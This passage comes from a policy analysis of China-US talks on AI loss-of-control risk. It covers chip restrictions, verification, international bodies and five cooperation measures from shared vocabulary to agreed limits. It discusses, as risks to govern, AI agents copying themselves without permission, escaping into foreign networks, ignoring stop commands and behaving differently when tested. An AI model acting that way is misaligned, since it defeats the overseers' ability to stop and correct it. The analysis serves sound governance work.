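Chips cause a sharper dispute. Several people at Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them with less computing power for safety tests, and that Washington would supply more if it really cared about safety. But a company could also use those chips to train a more capable model. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

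McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recommends combining pressure with a narrow dialogue because he does not expect Beijing to negotiate in good faith. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets conditions that conflict with this approach. According to AI Safety in China, she says that China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone, and that safety should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI and open-source models. So far, the chip restrictions have not ended the talks. Beijing threatened countermeasures in November but still promised closer cooperation on AI, which suggests that McGuire's combination is at least possible.

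Slowing development without affecting anyone's lead is much harder. When American executives called for a slower pace in September, a China Daily editorial described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", CNA reported. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

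Both fears make sense, but they concern different kinds of slowdown. If every developer stopped at once, the leading country would probably stay ahead, which is the fear expressed in China Daily, while Chinese companies could catch up if only American ones stopped, as Trump fears. A proposal that doesn't specify who must slow down and how anyone would check gives both governments a reason to reject it.

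### How far governments can check

At the Shanghai conference, several of Graylin's contacts suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin argues that governments can cooperate on shared vocabularies and procedures without trusting each other. He cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the American and Soviet navies tried to avoid dangerous encounters, as a precedent.

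The comparison only partly fits, because AI is harder to check from outside. A captain can see whether the other ship keeps its distance, and a nuclear inspector can measure uranium, but someone outside an AI company can't see what its agents are doing on the internal network. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to show that it was copied.

Large data centres are easier to observe, because a training run that uses thousands of chips for months would be difficult to hide completely. But inspectors who counted only the chips inside China would miss much of the training. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which they access through partners abroad. Inspectors also could not tell from a building's electricity use whether a company was training a new model or serving customers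 with an old one.

Political quarrels may also interrupt an agreement that is easy to check. China and the United States have had an agreement on military safety at sea since 1998. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. If the AI channel closed for 20 months in a similar quarrel, it would be unavailable when a mistaken retaliation was most likely. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a newer military memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it.

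Distrust is mutual. McGuire doubts Beijing's good faith, and Graylin's Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would honour its agreements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises a more practical difficulty, arguing that support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. The American Treasury secretary has been the public face of the talks, but the government's main testers of AI models work for the Commerce Department.

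### The other international bodies

China and the United States also meet in wider groups, though few include both governments and deal directly with loss of control.

| Body | Who takes part | What it contributes on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scientific exchange | Researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries, as individuals | Research priorities and principles for managing AI agents |
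| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists from China and Western countries | Joint statements, including proposed "red lines" |
| International network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China | Joint tests and advice on methods |
| ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI | National standards bodies, including those of China and the US | Voluntary standards, including one on controllability |
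| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Scientific summaries and discussion, but no binding rules |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding countries, with no major Western democracy | So far mainly plans for training and access to AI |

The Singapore Consensus has the most technical detail. It treats AI behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control. It recommends research into tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and into ways of verifying oversight that companies have handed to other AI systems. A companion document sets out ten principles for managing agents, including human oversight and "interruptibility", and compares how China, the United States, Singapore and the EU approach each one. The contributors include people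 from China's CAICT, the EU AI Office and the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes, but nobody from America's CAISI.

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety went further in Beijing in March 2024. One of their red lines was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the statement and sit on the steering committee of the Singapore exchange, so agreement among these groups is weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than agreement reached independently by different people.

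At the UN, concern about loss of control competes with other priorities. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that, among more than 1,500 submissions, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity to use AI. The governments' priority is understandable, since a country whose universities have hardly any computing power may worry more about falling behind than about a model copying itself in another country.

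WAICO, the organisation China proposed, appeals to such countries. At the conference in Shanghai, Xi offered people from developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. According to Tsinghua CISS, some American policymakers see WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. Graylin thinks that China does intend WAICO as a rival institution, but that its work could complement the UN's plans. He suggests that outside countries observe it and join its technical work on evaluation. Even if they do, an organisation with no major Western democracy among its members would be a poor place to negotiate limits on American developers.

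### Five measures in order of difficulty

The five measures below run from the least to the most demanding.

| Measure | What a government has to accept | Where existing texts overlap | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Shared definitions | Bletchley Declaration, the EU code, TC260's framework, ISO/IEC standards | Different terms and priorities |
| Incident notification | Admitting failures quickly | EU, Californian and Chinese reporting rules, and the September channel | No published list of incidents to report; fear of blame |
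| Shared test methods | Revealing how it tests models | The EU code, the Singapore Consensus, and the AI institutes' joint work | Tests that help developers build better hackers; China's absence from the institutes' founding group |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Relying on foreign results | An EU provision on foreign assessors, for high-risk systems only | No common pass mark; distrust of testers |
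| Agreed limits | Restricting its own developers | Chinese-American statements on nuclear and military decisions, and the scientists' red lines | Opposition from Trump, suspicion in China, and weak verification |

**Common vocabulary.** Chinese and American scholars have already tried to agree on AI terms, in an unofficial project started by the Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and the retired American officer John Allen. They agreed on 25 terms but could not settle the difference between autonomy and intelligence, according to Xiao and Zhu in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*. The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to "AI".

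In an emergency, an official who took "super intelligence incident" literally might not apply the term to an ordinary coding agent that had broken into a hospital's network. Negotiators could avoid having to agree on whether an agent is intelligent by defining an incident using facts that both sides can observe, such as whether the agent ignored a stop command or whether its developer knows where every copy is running.

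**Incident notification.** In the case of the port in Texas, a useful message from Beijing would tell Washington which system had escaped and when, which passwords it was using, and whether anyone could still stop it. A government that had ordered the attack might send the same message as an excuse. Washington could therefore ask Beijing to prove its claim by handing over the passwords and stopping the agent. If Beijing had ordered the attack, doing this would give up most of what the attack had gained.

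A government can tell another about an incident only if it knows about it. The United States has no federal law that requires developers to report loss of control, and California's reports go first to a state office. The US government might therefore learn from China that an American AI agent is in a Chinese network. Each government could improve the channel without the other's consent by requiring faster domestic reporting. Xiao also suggests joint or parallel exercises, in which officials could work through an imagined incident and compare when each would have called the other.

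Governments can share a test method without sharing the test. For example, two institutes could agree on how much time and computing power an agent gets, what counts as a successful copy, and how to record a failed attempt. Each could then write its own secret tasks, so a developer could not train its model on the answers. This fits Bessent's stated aim of exchanging good practice on pre-release testing. It would cost less than a joint laboratory and reveal less about what either country's models can do.

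**Mutual recognition of tests.** A natural start would be for countries to accept each other's measurements and decide for themselves what is safe. For example, if a laboratory in Shanghai found that an agent copied itself without permission in 2 of 100 runs, the AI Office in Brussels could accept that figure even if the EU and China disagreed about whether 2 percent was too high. Graylin reports a similar proposal from the Shanghai conference, under which countries would keep their own laws but build "interfaces" between them.

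The AI Office could guard against false results by repeating some of the runs. If the laboratory had falsified 20 runs and the office independently chose each run with a probability of one in ten, the chance of choosing none of the falsified runs would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. But agents often behave differently when someone repeats a task, so one mismatch would not prove fraud. Repeating runs would also require the laboratory to preserve complete records, including the exact version of the model, and a company might refuse to send those abroad.

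The statements on nuclear weapons and military decisions show that the two governments can agree on limits in principle. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua CISS, wants to extend the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia and add more detailed ways of assessing and controlling the risk. A similar limit for companies might forbid them to let a model copy itself outside their own servers without a person's approval. Few developers would lose business because of it, but a foreign government could hardly detect a violation until a copy turned up elsewhere. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check from outside, because large runs need large data centres. It would also be the hardest to negotiate, because it would restrict the models that each country hopes will keep it ahead or help it catch up.
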